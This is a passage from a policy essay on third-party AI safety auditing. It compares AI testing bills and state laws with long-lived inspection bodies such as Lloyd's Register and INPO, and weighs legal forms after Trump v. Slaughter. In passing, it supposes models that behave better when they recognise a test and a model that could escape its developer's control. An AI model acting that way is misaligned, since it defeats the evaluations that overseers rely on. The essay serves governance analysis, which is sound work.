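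The bill has not come close to passing. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and it was still in committee in early September. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, the bill expires and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

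### What the states have enacted

Illinois creates demand for audits, while California focuses on who may provide them. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* summarizes both approaches, along with a study in Virginia. The coalition advised on the Illinois bill and testified for the California ones, so it is not a neutral source.

The Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, update it every year, and undergo a yearly audit by an independent third party. It also sets rules for the auditor's access and for keeping and publishing the results. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require such audits.

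California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 and its companion law, AB 1405, on September 9, 2026. Some articles from August wrongly report that SB 813 had failed. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework, which means developers can choose not to take part. It takes effect on January 1. The state's Government Operations Agency will convene working groups on safety standards, and independent verification organizations (IVOs) will have to show expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and forbids anyone who is not on it to offer or conduct an AI audit.

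Connecticut's SB 5 sets up a pilot with up to five IVOs. Virginia's HB 797 only orders a study. It requires a legislative commission to recommend, by November 1, 2026, a law for licensing IVOs under a new or existing state agency. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if all goes well.

In the table, "none described" means that the Transparency Coalition and McNerney's office mention no such provision.

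| Law | Is testing mandatory? | Who licenses testers? | Who selects and pays? | Legal benefit of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly from 2028 | None described | The developer must arrange the audit | None described |
| California SB 813 | No | Government Operations Agency oversees standards for IVOs | The developer, if it volunteers | None described |
| California AB 1405 | No | The state, through compulsory registration | None described | None described |
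| Connecticut SB 5 | No general duty; a pilot | The pilot allows up to five IVOs | Unclear | Unclear |
| Virginia HB 797 | No; a study | The study considers a state agency | Undecided | Undecided |

The last column shows a problem for California in particular. If a good assessment brings a developer no legal benefit, the developer needs another reason to volunteer for one, perhaps customers or insurers that reward it. Without such a reason, California could have excellent standards and a well-kept register but very few assessments. A legislature could offer more, such as protection from some lawsuits, but then a weak assessment could leave the victims of a careless developer without compensation.

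A developer that needs an audit in Illinois could hire a firm from California's register, which might give that firm enough paid work to keep its staff. The two laws could therefore be more effective together than either would be alone, although federal override would threaten both.

The new laws and bills may also depend too heavily on one federal framework for their technical standards. The Transparency Coalition reports that state lawmakers use a 2023 framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology as a baseline, and calls it the only generally recognized framework for managing AI risk. The institute, CAISI's parent agency, is now revising it. A state that wants its testing system to outlast a hostile federal government should probably have its own standards to fall back on.

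### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the draft would have independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine a developer and its models. As in the FRONTIER Act, the developer could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

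Anthropic's draft bill differs from regulatory markets mainly by dropping the government licence that was supposed to keep private evaluators honest. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that evaluators can certify themselves, and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or decide what counts as a safe model. This is odd, because Anthropic's co-founder Clark helped to design regulatory markets.

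Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicts that auditors will compete to offer the "least bothersome" audits at the lowest price. Developers choose their own evaluators, and most would rather have a quick and friendly one, so a strict evaluator loses clients to a lenient one. Under the draft, nobody can remove the lenient one for low standards. A few developers might pay more for a respected name to impress customers, but the law most needs to reach the careless ones. Licensing would limit this competition by setting a minimum standard, but developers could still look for the most lenient licensed IVO.

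The draft also allows slower reporting in an emergency than the FRONTIER Act would. According to Bot Mutiny, it requires an evaluator to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing its assessment. If an evaluator found in the first week of a two-month assessment that a model could escape its developer's control, it could apparently wait until the end to tell the government. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours would start when the IVO reached its conclusion about the danger.

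The draft would make it harder than the FRONTIER Act would for the government to act on the warning. Both bills set the threshold for harm at more than 50 people or more than $1 billion. But the draft requires the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court first, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary issue an order and defend it in court later. Hashim notes that under the draft the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that an order could do to the developer and its users. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm that could result if no order is issued.

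Anthropic has some reason to be wary of executive power. The government kept two of the company's models off the market in June, and an order that an official can issue in a day is easy to abuse. The FRONTIER Act would also limit that power. Its emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, and orders would expire unless the Secretary renewed them. A law could therefore guard against a vindictive administration and still require evaluators to be licensed, so fear of abusive suspension orders is a weak argument against licensing.

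An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the draft contains "sensible policies" that the company has promoted since June. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, later explained that Anthropic had turned those ideas into legal text because congressional offices wanted to see what they would look like. In the statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Cimino adds that the draft leaves out some things the company would eventually like to see in law. Mowshowitz replies that lawmakers will treat such a text as what the company is asking for. This seems right, since an understaffed office may well start from whatever text it has.

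Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company will rewrite the part that overrides state laws. Cimino called that part "not precise enough" and suggested that later proposals would address some other complaints, but made no specific promise to add licensing. Even Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on AI that automates AI research, so combining the two might produce a stronger bill than either.

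### What officials could change without a new law

Anthropic's draft would be the hardest of these measures to update. Evaluators could improve their methods, and competition might encourage some of them to. But if most settled on a useless test, only Congress could require a better one. Nat Purser of AVERI argues that a federal law displacing state safety laws should at least create a system that "can evolve in time".

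The FRONTIER Act leaves much more to regulation. The Under Secretary would review the minimum requirements for developers' frameworks every year, and could change the minimum requirements for assessments and the conflict-of-interest rules at any time, after public notice and comment. For instance, if testers found that models behave better when they recognize a test, the Under Secretary could require IVOs to use tests that the models don't recognize.

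The thresholds are less flexible, because the Under Secretary may raise them but not lower them. This could matter a great deal for the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 0.75 × 10²⁶ in two years. A company that built only models of that size would then fall outside the bill, although its models were just as dangerous as those the bill covers now. Congress would have to pass another law to cover the company again.

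The rule on outdated methods could also backfire. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if new technology has made its methods obsolete. This works well when only one IVO's methods are out of date. But if all IVOs rely on similar tests, those tests could become obsolete at the same time, and the Under Secretary would have to choose between revoking every licence and ignoring the rule. Giving IVOs time to replace obsolete tests before they lose their licences would avoid this.

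The state laws also differ in how easily their requirements can change. California's working groups can revise their standards as they learn more, while only the legislature can change the basic audit duty in Illinois. But Illinois developers update their own frameworks every year, so part of what the auditor checks will change without new legislation. A company could use these updates to replace a promise it had trouble keeping with an easier one.

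Officials who can tighten a rule can usually loosen it too. The commerce secretary appoints the Under Secretary, so a new administration could choose someone who prefers short assessments and loose conflict-of-interest rules, and have both in place within a year or two. The six-month reporting minimum and the 72-hour referral would stay in place, because only Congress could remove them.

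## Which inspection bodies in other fields have lasted, and why?

A few private inspection bodies in other fields have lasted for decades, as a testing system for AI would need to. Lloyd's Register has graded ships since the 1760s, and Underwriters Laboratories (UL) has tested electrical and fire equipment since 1894. The Joint Commission has accredited American hospitals since the early 1950s, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has monitored American nuclear plants since 1979. All four now get most of their money from the industries they inspect, yet insurers or regulators act on their findings.

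### Lloyd's Register and the marine insurers

To price a voyage, a marine insurer in eighteenth-century London had to either inspect the ship or trust a description from someone who might want to mislead. In 1760 a group at Edward Lloyd's coffee house set up a society to inspect ships for all its members. Its Register Book, first published in 1764, gave each hull a letter and each ship's equipment a number, so the best ships were A1. According to Lloyd's Register's *Brief history*, subscriptions to the book paid for the surveyors. The main buyers of the ratings were therefore insurers, who would lose money if a rating was too generous.

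The insurers ran the society for their own benefit, which nearly destroyed it. They held almost every seat on its committee and fined subscribers who showed the book to outsiders, according to the University of Oxford's *The “A1” Reputation of the Lloyd’s Register of Shipping*. In 1797 the society decided that a ship built in London could stay in the first class for thirteen years, while an identical ship from another British port got only eight. Angry shipowners started a rival register in 1799. It became known as the Red Book, and the insurers' register as the Green Book.

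Neither of the two rival ship registers, the Green Book and the Red Book, could drive the other out, and both lost subscribers. Between 1800 and 1833 the Green Book went from 233 subscribers to 163, and the Red Book from 125 to 75. By then the Green Book had about £1,000 left, and shipowners were keeping the Red Book going with their own money. The two merged in 1834 under a committee of eight insurers, eight shipowners and eight merchants. The new register had 721 subscribers in its first year, about three times as many as the old ones combined, though it also charged much less.

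The University of Oxford case study concludes that competition made the ratings less accurate, but its figures show only that customers stopped buying them, perhaps because of the price or the quarrel. Competition also did some good later. Critics in Liverpool thought Lloyd's Register was too slow to adapt, and in 1862 insurers there started their own register for iron ships. A year later Lloyd's Register refused to class a ship with a steel hull because its surveyors thought steel was brittle and unreliable. It changed its mind in 1867. It took over the Liverpool register in 1885, and by 1888 nine in ten of the ships it classed were steel.

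The merged society paid its surveyors in the ports £150 to £200 a year, when a skilled city worker earned about £50, and forbade them to invest in ships they inspected. It also moved them from port to port so that they didn't become too friendly with local shipbuilders. Chiodo has a similar worry about auditors who get invited to Friday drinks.

Parliament began to rely on Lloyd's Register only when the society was about a century old. In 1864 it required tests of ships' cables to the society's specifications. Less scrupulous testing firms soon appeared, and in 1871 the government asked Lloyd's Register to do all the testing. In 1890 Parliament turned the society's rule against overloading ships into law. By then Lloyd's Register classed more than half of the world's shipping.

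### The Erika and the Prestige

Shipowners now choose and pay the society that classes their ships, and many governments let the same societies do legally required inspections. An owner who dislikes one society's demands can try another. The Erika, an aging tanker, moved from the French society Bureau Veritas to the Italian society RINA in 1998. In December 1999 it broke in two off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. Three years later the Prestige, a 26-year-old tanker that the American Bureau of Shipping had classed, broke up off northwestern Spain and spilled roughly three times as much.

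Both societies are still in business, although courts treated them differently. French courts convicted RINA and the oil company Total over the pollution, and France's highest court upheld the convictions in 2012. Spain sued the American Bureau of Shipping in New York and lost in 2012 because the appeals court found no evidence that the society had been reckless.

The European Union tightened its rules for classification societies in 2001, and soon afterwards created a maritime safety agency that inspects their work. A 2009 regulation let the European Commission fine the societies and required them to set up an independent body to assess their quality systems. The EU also sped up the retirement of single-hull tankers like the Erika and the Prestige, so better classification can explain only part of any later fall in oil spills.

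### Underwriters Laboratories

In the 1890s, fire insurers were covering buildings full of electrical equipment too new to have a track record. William Merrill, a young electrical engineer, inspected the installations at the 1893 Chicago World's Fair, which had no major electrical fire. According to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*, Merrill opened a testing laboratory above a fire patrol station in 1894, with two employees, $350 of equipment and modest support from two regional insurers' organizations.

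In 1903 a fire at Chicago's Iroquois Theatre killed about 600 people. UL Research Institutes' *Lessons Learned From Chicago’s Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire* says the fire helped inspire UL's label, which Merrill introduced in 1906. Merrill had apparently noticed how easily firms could sell fire equipment that didn't work.

A label is useful only if the product in the shop matches the one that passed the test. In a 1914 speech reprinted in *Fire Protection History-Part 91* (Schulte, 2012), Merrill called a laboratory test of a sample "of itself, insufficient". By then 60% of UL's work took place outside its laboratories. Inspectors visited about 1,000 factories, daily if necessary, and attached labels only to goods that matched the tested sample. For some industries, UL also retested products that customers had used for months or years.

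Insurers, who paid for fire damage, stopped supporting Underwriters Laboratories (UL) directly after 22 years because manufacturers' fees could now cover its costs, according to the company history *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*. *Behind the UL Label* (Popular Electronics, 1955) reports that those fees were by then its only income. UL now depended on the companies whose products might start fires, and it could have begun selling its label to any manufacturer who paid. It probably avoided this because insurers and building inspectors kept looking for the label, and manufacturers wouldn't have paid for one that those people ignored.

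UL's label has sometimes appeared on products that failed. Central Sprinkler sold UL-listed Omega fire sprinklers, some of which could stick shut after years in a building because of a faulty rubber seal. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission announced a recall of about 8 million of them in 1998. In 2001 the manufacturer recalled some 35 million more sprinklers with similar seals, and UL later stopped listing sprinklers that relied on such seals. Tests of new sprinklers couldn't easily have caught this fault, but retests of used products, like Merrill's, could find this kind of problem.

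Investors now own part of UL's testing business. The original nonprofit moved its testing work into a separate company, now called UL Solutions, in 2012, according to a filing by that company. In April 2024 UL Standards & Engagement, a nonprofit in the UL group, sold 38.87 million of the company's shares to the public at $28 each, for about $1.09 billion. None of the money went to the company, according to Latham & Watkins (2024), a law firm that worked on the sale. The seller planned to spend it on writing standards, public advocacy and safety research.

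The nonprofit kept control through special shares with ten votes each. UL Solutions' *Prospectus Supplement* (2025) for a further share sale that December puts the nonprofit's remaining votes at 94.3% of the total. If all its shares carry ten votes, it holds about 62% of the company's shares. It could sell down to a tenth of the company and still outvote all other shareholders combined, unless the sales triggered a clause that converts its shares into ordinary ones.

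It is too early to know whether shareholders will push for easier tests. UL Solutions reports that it keeps about 99% of its 500 largest customers, but it counts a customer as kept if it still earns revenue from any part of that customer's business in later years. The figure also doesn't show whether customers stay because people trust the mark or because the tests are easy.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

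In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants voluntarily founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police one another. They had realized that the public and the government would punish all of them for the next accident, whoever caused it. The title of the main scholarly study of INPO, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, describes their position well.

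There was a financial reason too. Under the US Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute. Devanney, who writes a blog about nuclear power, argues that the plants were in effect insuring one another.

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a US national commission considered INPO as a model for the oil industry. According to its report *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), INPO at the time inspected every site every two years with a team of about twenty. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and about two more on the report and its review. INPO paid as well as the industry did, which helped it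 keep its experts.

INPO then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and revealed every site's grade. An executive whose site got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant problems bad enough to trigger a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At a larger dinner, INPO announced only the sites that had earned a 1. The industry helps write the standards behind these grades, but "INPO decides", according to slides on the website of the think tank CSIS.

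The plants' owners also shared an insurance company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Its staff could look at the grades in INPO's office but couldn't take copies. It charged less to insure well-rated plants, and according to *Changing Business as Usual*, the insurer's board would quickly have discussed dropping any owner that left INPO. INPO also told the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), about serious problems at particular plants. The public didn't see the grades, which probably made executives more willing to talk frankly but meant that people living near a plant graded 4 didn't know its grade.

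INPO's reputation comes largely from Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent letters and held meetings, but the owner's response didn't satisfy it. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. When the owner proposed a plan to restart it, an industry panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. *Changing Business as Usual* treats this as the moment INPO proved its power. But peer pressure took more than three years to work, and it worked only after a regulator had closed the plant.

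The worst problem INPO missed was probably at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002, workers there discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin metal lining to hold in the cooling water. Both INPO and the NRC had inspected the plant for years without catching it. As part of the industry's response, an industry advisory group and INPO's staff wrote INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticized INPO for inspecting some plants with too little skepticism, and asked whether depending on the industry's money makes it less impartial.

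A year after Three Mile Island, American reactors ran about 60% of the time, and by the late 2000s they ran more than 90% of the time, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). INPO deserves some of the credit, but several weak plants also closed, which can raise the average without improving any other plant. In *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012), Davis and Wolfram linked part of the improvement to deregulated electricity markets and to companies buying one another's reactors.

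Membership looks cheap for an established plant. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, or about $950,000 for each of 104 reactors. INPO executive Jeff Place said that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). On those rough figures, INPO would pay for itself by preventing one such shutdown per reactor every ten years.

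New reactor companies are less convinced of INPO's value. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot program for new reactors had joined even INPO's program for suppliers. In July 2026 TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO itself, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). The NRC plans to inspect plants less, which its chair has justified by citing the industry's strong safety culture. But INPO membership is voluntary, so a startup could get fewer government inspections and no INPO inspections.

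### The Joint Commission

American surgeons began inspecting hospitals because many were so bad. By 1919 the American College of Surgeons had visited 692 hospitals with at least 100 beds and found that only 89 met its short list of minimum standards. It burned the results to keep them from the press. The college continued the inspections until it could no longer afford them. In 1951 it joined with associations of doctors and hospitals to found what is now the Joint Commission.

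The commission became powerful in 1965, when Congress created Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans. The government had about a year to decide which of thousands of hospitals it could pay, and it had few inspectors. The law therefore treated hospitals the commission had accredited as meeting most of Medicare's conditions. Other hospitals could qualify through a state inspection. The law also prevented the government from setting standards higher than the commission's. In 1972 Congress removed that limit and had the government check a sample of accredited hospitals.

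Those checks showed that the commission often missed serious deficiencies. *CMS Needs Additional Authority to Adequately Oversee Patient Safety in Hospitals* (Government Accountability Office, 2004) examined 500 accredited hospitals that state agencies had inspected between 2000 and 2002. The state agencies found serious deficiencies at 157 of them. The commission had found no serious deficiencies at 123 of those 157 hospitals (78%).

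The Joint Commission switched to unannounced inspections in 2006. In 2008 Congress ended the commission's automatic government approval, and since 2010 it has had to apply for approval like its competitors. It still accredits most American hospitals, which pay it for the service.

There is little evidence that accreditation improves hospitals more than state inspection does. *Association Between Patient Outcomes and Accreditation in US Hospitals* (Lam et al., 2018) compared about 3,300 accredited hospitals with about 1,100 that relied on state inspections, using the records of more than 4 million older patients. Among patients with common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at the others, a difference too small to meet the study's standard for significance. Death rates after surgery were the same. Accredited hospitals had slightly fewer medical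 readmissions but slightly lower patient ratings. Every hospital in the study was inspected in some way, so the study can't show how hospitals would perform without inspection.

*Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted during the week of a surprise inspection with patients admitted to the same hospital in the three weeks before and after. The share who died within 30 days was 7.03% for inspection weeks and 7.21% for the other weeks. The difference is small, but it suggests that hospitals can do better when inspectors are present and that they return to their usual habits afterwards.

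### What the four have in common

| | Lloyd's Register and other ship classification societies | Underwriters Laboratories | INPO | Joint Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding crisis | No single disaster; insurers couldn't judge ships | Fire risk from new electrical equipment | Three Mile Island | Poor hospitals, then the cost of inspecting them |
| Who pays | Insurers and other subscribers at first, shipowners now | Insurers at first, then manufacturers | Utilities, by number of reactors | Hospitals |
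| Who relies on the verdict | Insurers, cargo owners, governments | Insurers, building inspectors, buyers | Other utilities, their insurer, the NRC | Medicare |
| Cost of a bad verdict to whoever gets it | Higher premiums, lost cargo | No label, so fewer sales | Embarrassment before peers, higher premiums, possible shutdown | Loss of the easiest route to Medicare money |
| Worst failure | The split of 1799–1833; later, the Erika and the Prestige | Listed sprinklers that could stick shut | Davis-Besse | Missed serious deficiencies at most of the hospitals where states found them |
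| Recovery | Merger in 1834; EU oversight after the spills | Recalls and a stricter standard | New safety culture principles | Surprise inspections; loss of its special legal status |

These bodies may have survived because someone who relies on their verdicts loses money when the verdicts are wrong. This explanation fits Lloyd's Register, the early UL and INPO. It fits the Joint Commission poorly, since Medicare pays for treatment at weak hospitals too, and patients suffer most of the harm. Having such a user is also not enough by itself, since the Green Book nearly went bankrupt even though insurers backed it from the start.

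Legal recognition helped the Joint Commission a lot, but Lloyd's Register operated for about a century without it, and INPO still has little. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), Place says that accrediting training programs is the only part of INPO's work directly tied to NRC regulation. In general, lawmakers recognized bodies that were already doing the job. Lawmakers who require AI audits before there are enough good auditors are attempting something harder.

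Monopoly doesn't explain much about why these bodies have lasted either. UL competes with other laboratories that the US workplace safety agency recognizes, and the Joint Commission kept most of its market after it lost its privilege. Fear of another member's accident explains INPO's survival very well, but it hardly explains the survival of the others. In shipping, for example, a shipowner may get more cargo when a rival's ship sinks.

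In all four cases, someone needs the inspectors' verdict to make a routine decision. An insurer has to set a premium, a building inspector has to approve the wiring, and Medicare has to decide which hospitals to pay. These decisions keep coming up even when nobody is worried about safety, so the inspectors have work between disasters. Under the September accord on AI, by contrast, no insurer, customer or regulator has to see an auditor's report before making a decision.

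### The inspectors that disappeared

This comparison suffers from survivorship bias because it draws conclusions from the survivors without looking at the failures. Suppose 100 inspection bodies open, 80 backed by insurers and 20 not, and 5% of each group last a century. Four of the five survivors would be backed by insurers. Someone who studied only those five might conclude that insurers helped them last, even though the backing made no difference.

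Some oversight schemes have failed. The Liverpool register lost its independence after 23 years, even though insurers backed it. *Changing Business as Usual* describes two other failures, both of voluntary schemes. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission began letting large investment banks assess their own risks, and four years later its chairman called the program "fundamentally flawed" and closed it. American electric utilities promised to manage toxic coal ash under a voluntary plan, and the Environmental Protection Agency refrained from regulating it. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

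Neither scheme seems to have produced an outside verdict that anyone needed for a routine decision, which fits the explanation above. But the oil spill commission picked these two cases to illustrate the limits of self-policing, so they are not a fair sample. A proper test would start from a list of every inspection body founded in some period, as Lewis did for federal agencies, but I know of no such list for private inspectors.

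Survival is also weak evidence that an inspector is good. The Joint Commission kept most of its market while it was missing most of the problem hospitals. A lenient inspector may outlast a strict one if companies can choose their inspector. A good body can also fail to last, as the Office of Technology Assessment did.

### Where AI differs

AI has even fewer leading companies than nuclear power has utilities, so the six chief executives or presidents who signed the September accord could easily meet each year to hear one another's grades. But a nuclear utility in 1980 usually had its own territory and could lend engineers to a struggling neighbor without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, so a frank account of a rival's weaknesses would be commercially valuable. A tester with only six possible clients also has more to lose by offending one than a classification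 society does.

The oil industry had similar doubts about copying INPO. *Changing Business as Usual* lists concerns about trade secrets, changing technology, and the risk that cooperating on safety would lead to antitrust claims. It recommended a safety institute anyway, and insisted that the institute be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby group. But in 2011 the industry founded its Center for Offshore Safety inside that lobby group. An AI safety institute could easily end up inside a trade body too, because an existing one already has the staff and the members.

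Speed is a bigger difference. Lloyd's Register took four years to change its mind about steel, and by then an AI model would be several generations out of date. But Lloyd's Register also listed the first iron ships as "experimental", which warned insurers without keeping the ships out of the register. An AI tester might usefully do the same with a new kind of model that its methods don't yet cover well. A rough equivalent of Merrill's factory visits would be to check regularly that the model customers are using is still the one that passed.

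The insurers may be the hardest part to copy. Marine and fire insurers saw losses all the time, so they could learn whether ships rated A1 sank less often. Insurers of AI will see plenty of small losses, such as deleted files or bad advice to customers, and could use them to judge testers of everyday reliability. But they have almost no data on catastrophes. Officials would face the same problem in judging private regulators by outcomes.

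Insurers may also decide not to cover AI at all. The marine and fire insurers wanted inspections because they were already exposed to the risk, but some insurers today have asked regulators to let them exclude AI from their policies. An insurer that excludes AI has no reason to pay for a rating of it. Brundage and colleagues want governments to approve or reject these requests quickly, and to require any frontier developer that sells to government to have insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. This requirement would give at least some insurers a reason to care what the testers find.

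## What legal form can survive a change of government?

Lloyd's Register and UL never needed the power to enter a shipyard or factory without permission, because insurers wanted their verdicts. An AI testing body may need powers that only a government can grant, such as the power to examine a model that its developer would rather keep private. A government can also take those powers away, and the body's legal form determines who can do so and how long it takes.

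A hostile government can stop a testing body by closing it, cutting its budget, replacing its head or redirecting its work. The last two are usually the quickest, and outsiders may hardly notice them. The table compares six legal forms, mostly under American law.

| Form | Who can close it | Who can cut its budget | Who can replace its head | Who can redirect it | Shortest time to change its course |
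|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office created by executive action, such as CAISI | The department or the president | Congress or the department | The department | The department | Days |
| Agency created by statute | Congress, by passing a law | Congress, every year | The president | The president, within the statute's limits | Days |
| Commission with protected members | Congress, by passing a law | Congress, every year | The president, in most cases since June 2026 | The president, through new members | Days (formerly years) |
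| Body answering to Congress | Congress | Congress, every year | Congress, if the law is well drafted | Congress | One budget cycle |
| Private body with powers recognized in law | Its own board, though Congress or a court can end its powers | Whoever pays its fees | Its own board | The agency that oversees it | Months |
| Body founded by several states or countries | The members together, or one whose exit ruins it | Each member, for its own share | The members together | The members together | Often a year or more |

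A statute mainly protects an agency against closure. Lewis found that agencies established by statute close less often, but did not count those that stayed open under a new head with new orders. The legislature can also amend or repeal the statute. In September 2026 the government of Queensland, Australia, announced that it would merge its racing integrity commission back into the body that runs the sport. Tupikova (2026), in *Queensland Will Fold Its Racing Integrity Commission Into Racing Queensland*, notes that the state had separated the two only ten years earlier.

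### Trump v. Slaughter

For about ninety years, American lawmakers who wanted to limit the president's control over an agency could set it up as a commission. Its members came from both parties and served staggered terms, and the president could fire them only for a reason such as neglect or misconduct. If an AI commission had five members serving five-year terms, with one term ending each year, a new president would have had to wait up to three years to appoint a majority.

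That protection is now mostly gone. In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but didn't accuse them of neglect or misconduct. Slaughter sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case in which the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that Franklin Roosevelt had unlawfully fired a member of the same commission. On June 29, 2026, the Court overruled that case by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

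Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president. Officials use that power on the president's behalf, so the president must be able to fire them. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court, and Roberts held that all of this is executive work.

A new president could therefore fire all five members of the imaginary AI commission on the first day in office. Reserving some seats for the other party would no longer help much, because a president can fire those members and leave the seats empty. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Trump has done this at the FTC.

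The ruling directly covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the members of dozens of similar commissions probably now serve at the president's pleasure. It leaves open whether the same applies to lower officials and civil servants. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the majority's language was "extraordinarily broad" and noted that the Court made no exception for civil service protections. A president who could fire the engineer who ran a test, and not only the agency's director, might be able to bury the result without having to find a new director willing to do it.

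### Why the Federal Reserve is different

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. In August 2025 Trump had tried to fire one of its governors, Lisa Cook, over alleged mortgage fraud, which Cook denies. No president had tried to remove a governor before in the bank's 111-year history. According to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), five justices held that Cook was entitled to notice and a chance to respond before being removed. Cook stays in office while the case continues, and the Court didn't decide whether fraud of this kind would justify firing her.

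The exception rests on history. The majority treated the Federal Reserve as the successor to the First and Second Banks of the United States, founded in 1791 and 1816, which influenced monetary policy without full presidential control. AI testing has no comparable predecessor. Congress probably couldn't get around this by giving the job to the Federal Reserve, because the majority wrote that Congress may not assign it powers "attenuated from monetary policy". Jones Day's *SCOTUS* notes that Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in dissent, asked whether all of the Federal Reserve's existing regulatory powers would meet that standard.

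### What the ruling leaves for an AI testing body

Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a mandate from Congress "against private parties". A body that could order the developer to withdraw the imaginary model Heron would clearly exercise executive power. A body that licensed private testers would almost certainly do so too, because it would write rules and revoke licences. Congress can create either kind of body but probably can't protect its head from dismissal by the president.

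A body that only tests models and reports what it finds has a better chance of keeping its protection. Roberts left Congress free to set up agencies to assist with its own functions, and cited an older ruling that treated powers "of an investigative and informative nature" as possible aids to lawmaking. But earlier in the opinion he approved of a description of investigative powers as quintessentially executive. Perhaps he meant that investigating to inform lawmakers differs from investigating to punish a company. In AI testing, the same investigation could serve both purposes. The dissenters listed the Chemical Safety Board, which mainly investigates accidents and recommends changes, among the agencies whose members the president could now fire.

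One response is to separate fact-finding from enforcement. A body that answers to Congress could publish the finding that Heron can break into a hospital's network, and the Commerce Department could decide whether to suspend the model. A president could fire the commerce secretary for wanting to act, but the hospital would still have the finding. The weakness is that a body with no power to compel a developer to give it access depends on goodwill or on a congressional subpoena.

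The Congressional Research Service describes other tools that Congress still has, including quorums and supermajority votes. If loosening a test took four votes out of five, a bare majority from one party couldn't do it alone. A quorum is riskier, because if the commission needed three members to act, a president who disliked testing could block it by firing three of the five. The safest duties are those that apply even when nobody in government acts. One example is a yearly audit that a developer must arrange whether or not the commission has a quorum. The FRONTIER Act's requirement to hire an IVO, by contrast, begins only after an official issues the first licence.

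Rules about how to fire someone seem to offer little protection. A 2022 law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, the official who looks for waste and misconduct inside an agency. In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 of them without doing so. A judge later found that he had broken the law, but didn't reinstate them, partly because Trump could give notice and fire them again a month later.

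The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) responds to *Slaughter* by proposing to move testing outside government. Private auditors would do the testing, and a federal clearinghouse would accredit them and assign them to developers. The auditors would keep their jobs after an election, but the clearinghouse's head might be replaced, and a new head could weaken the testing standard by accrediting more lenient auditors.

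### The Office of Technology Assessment

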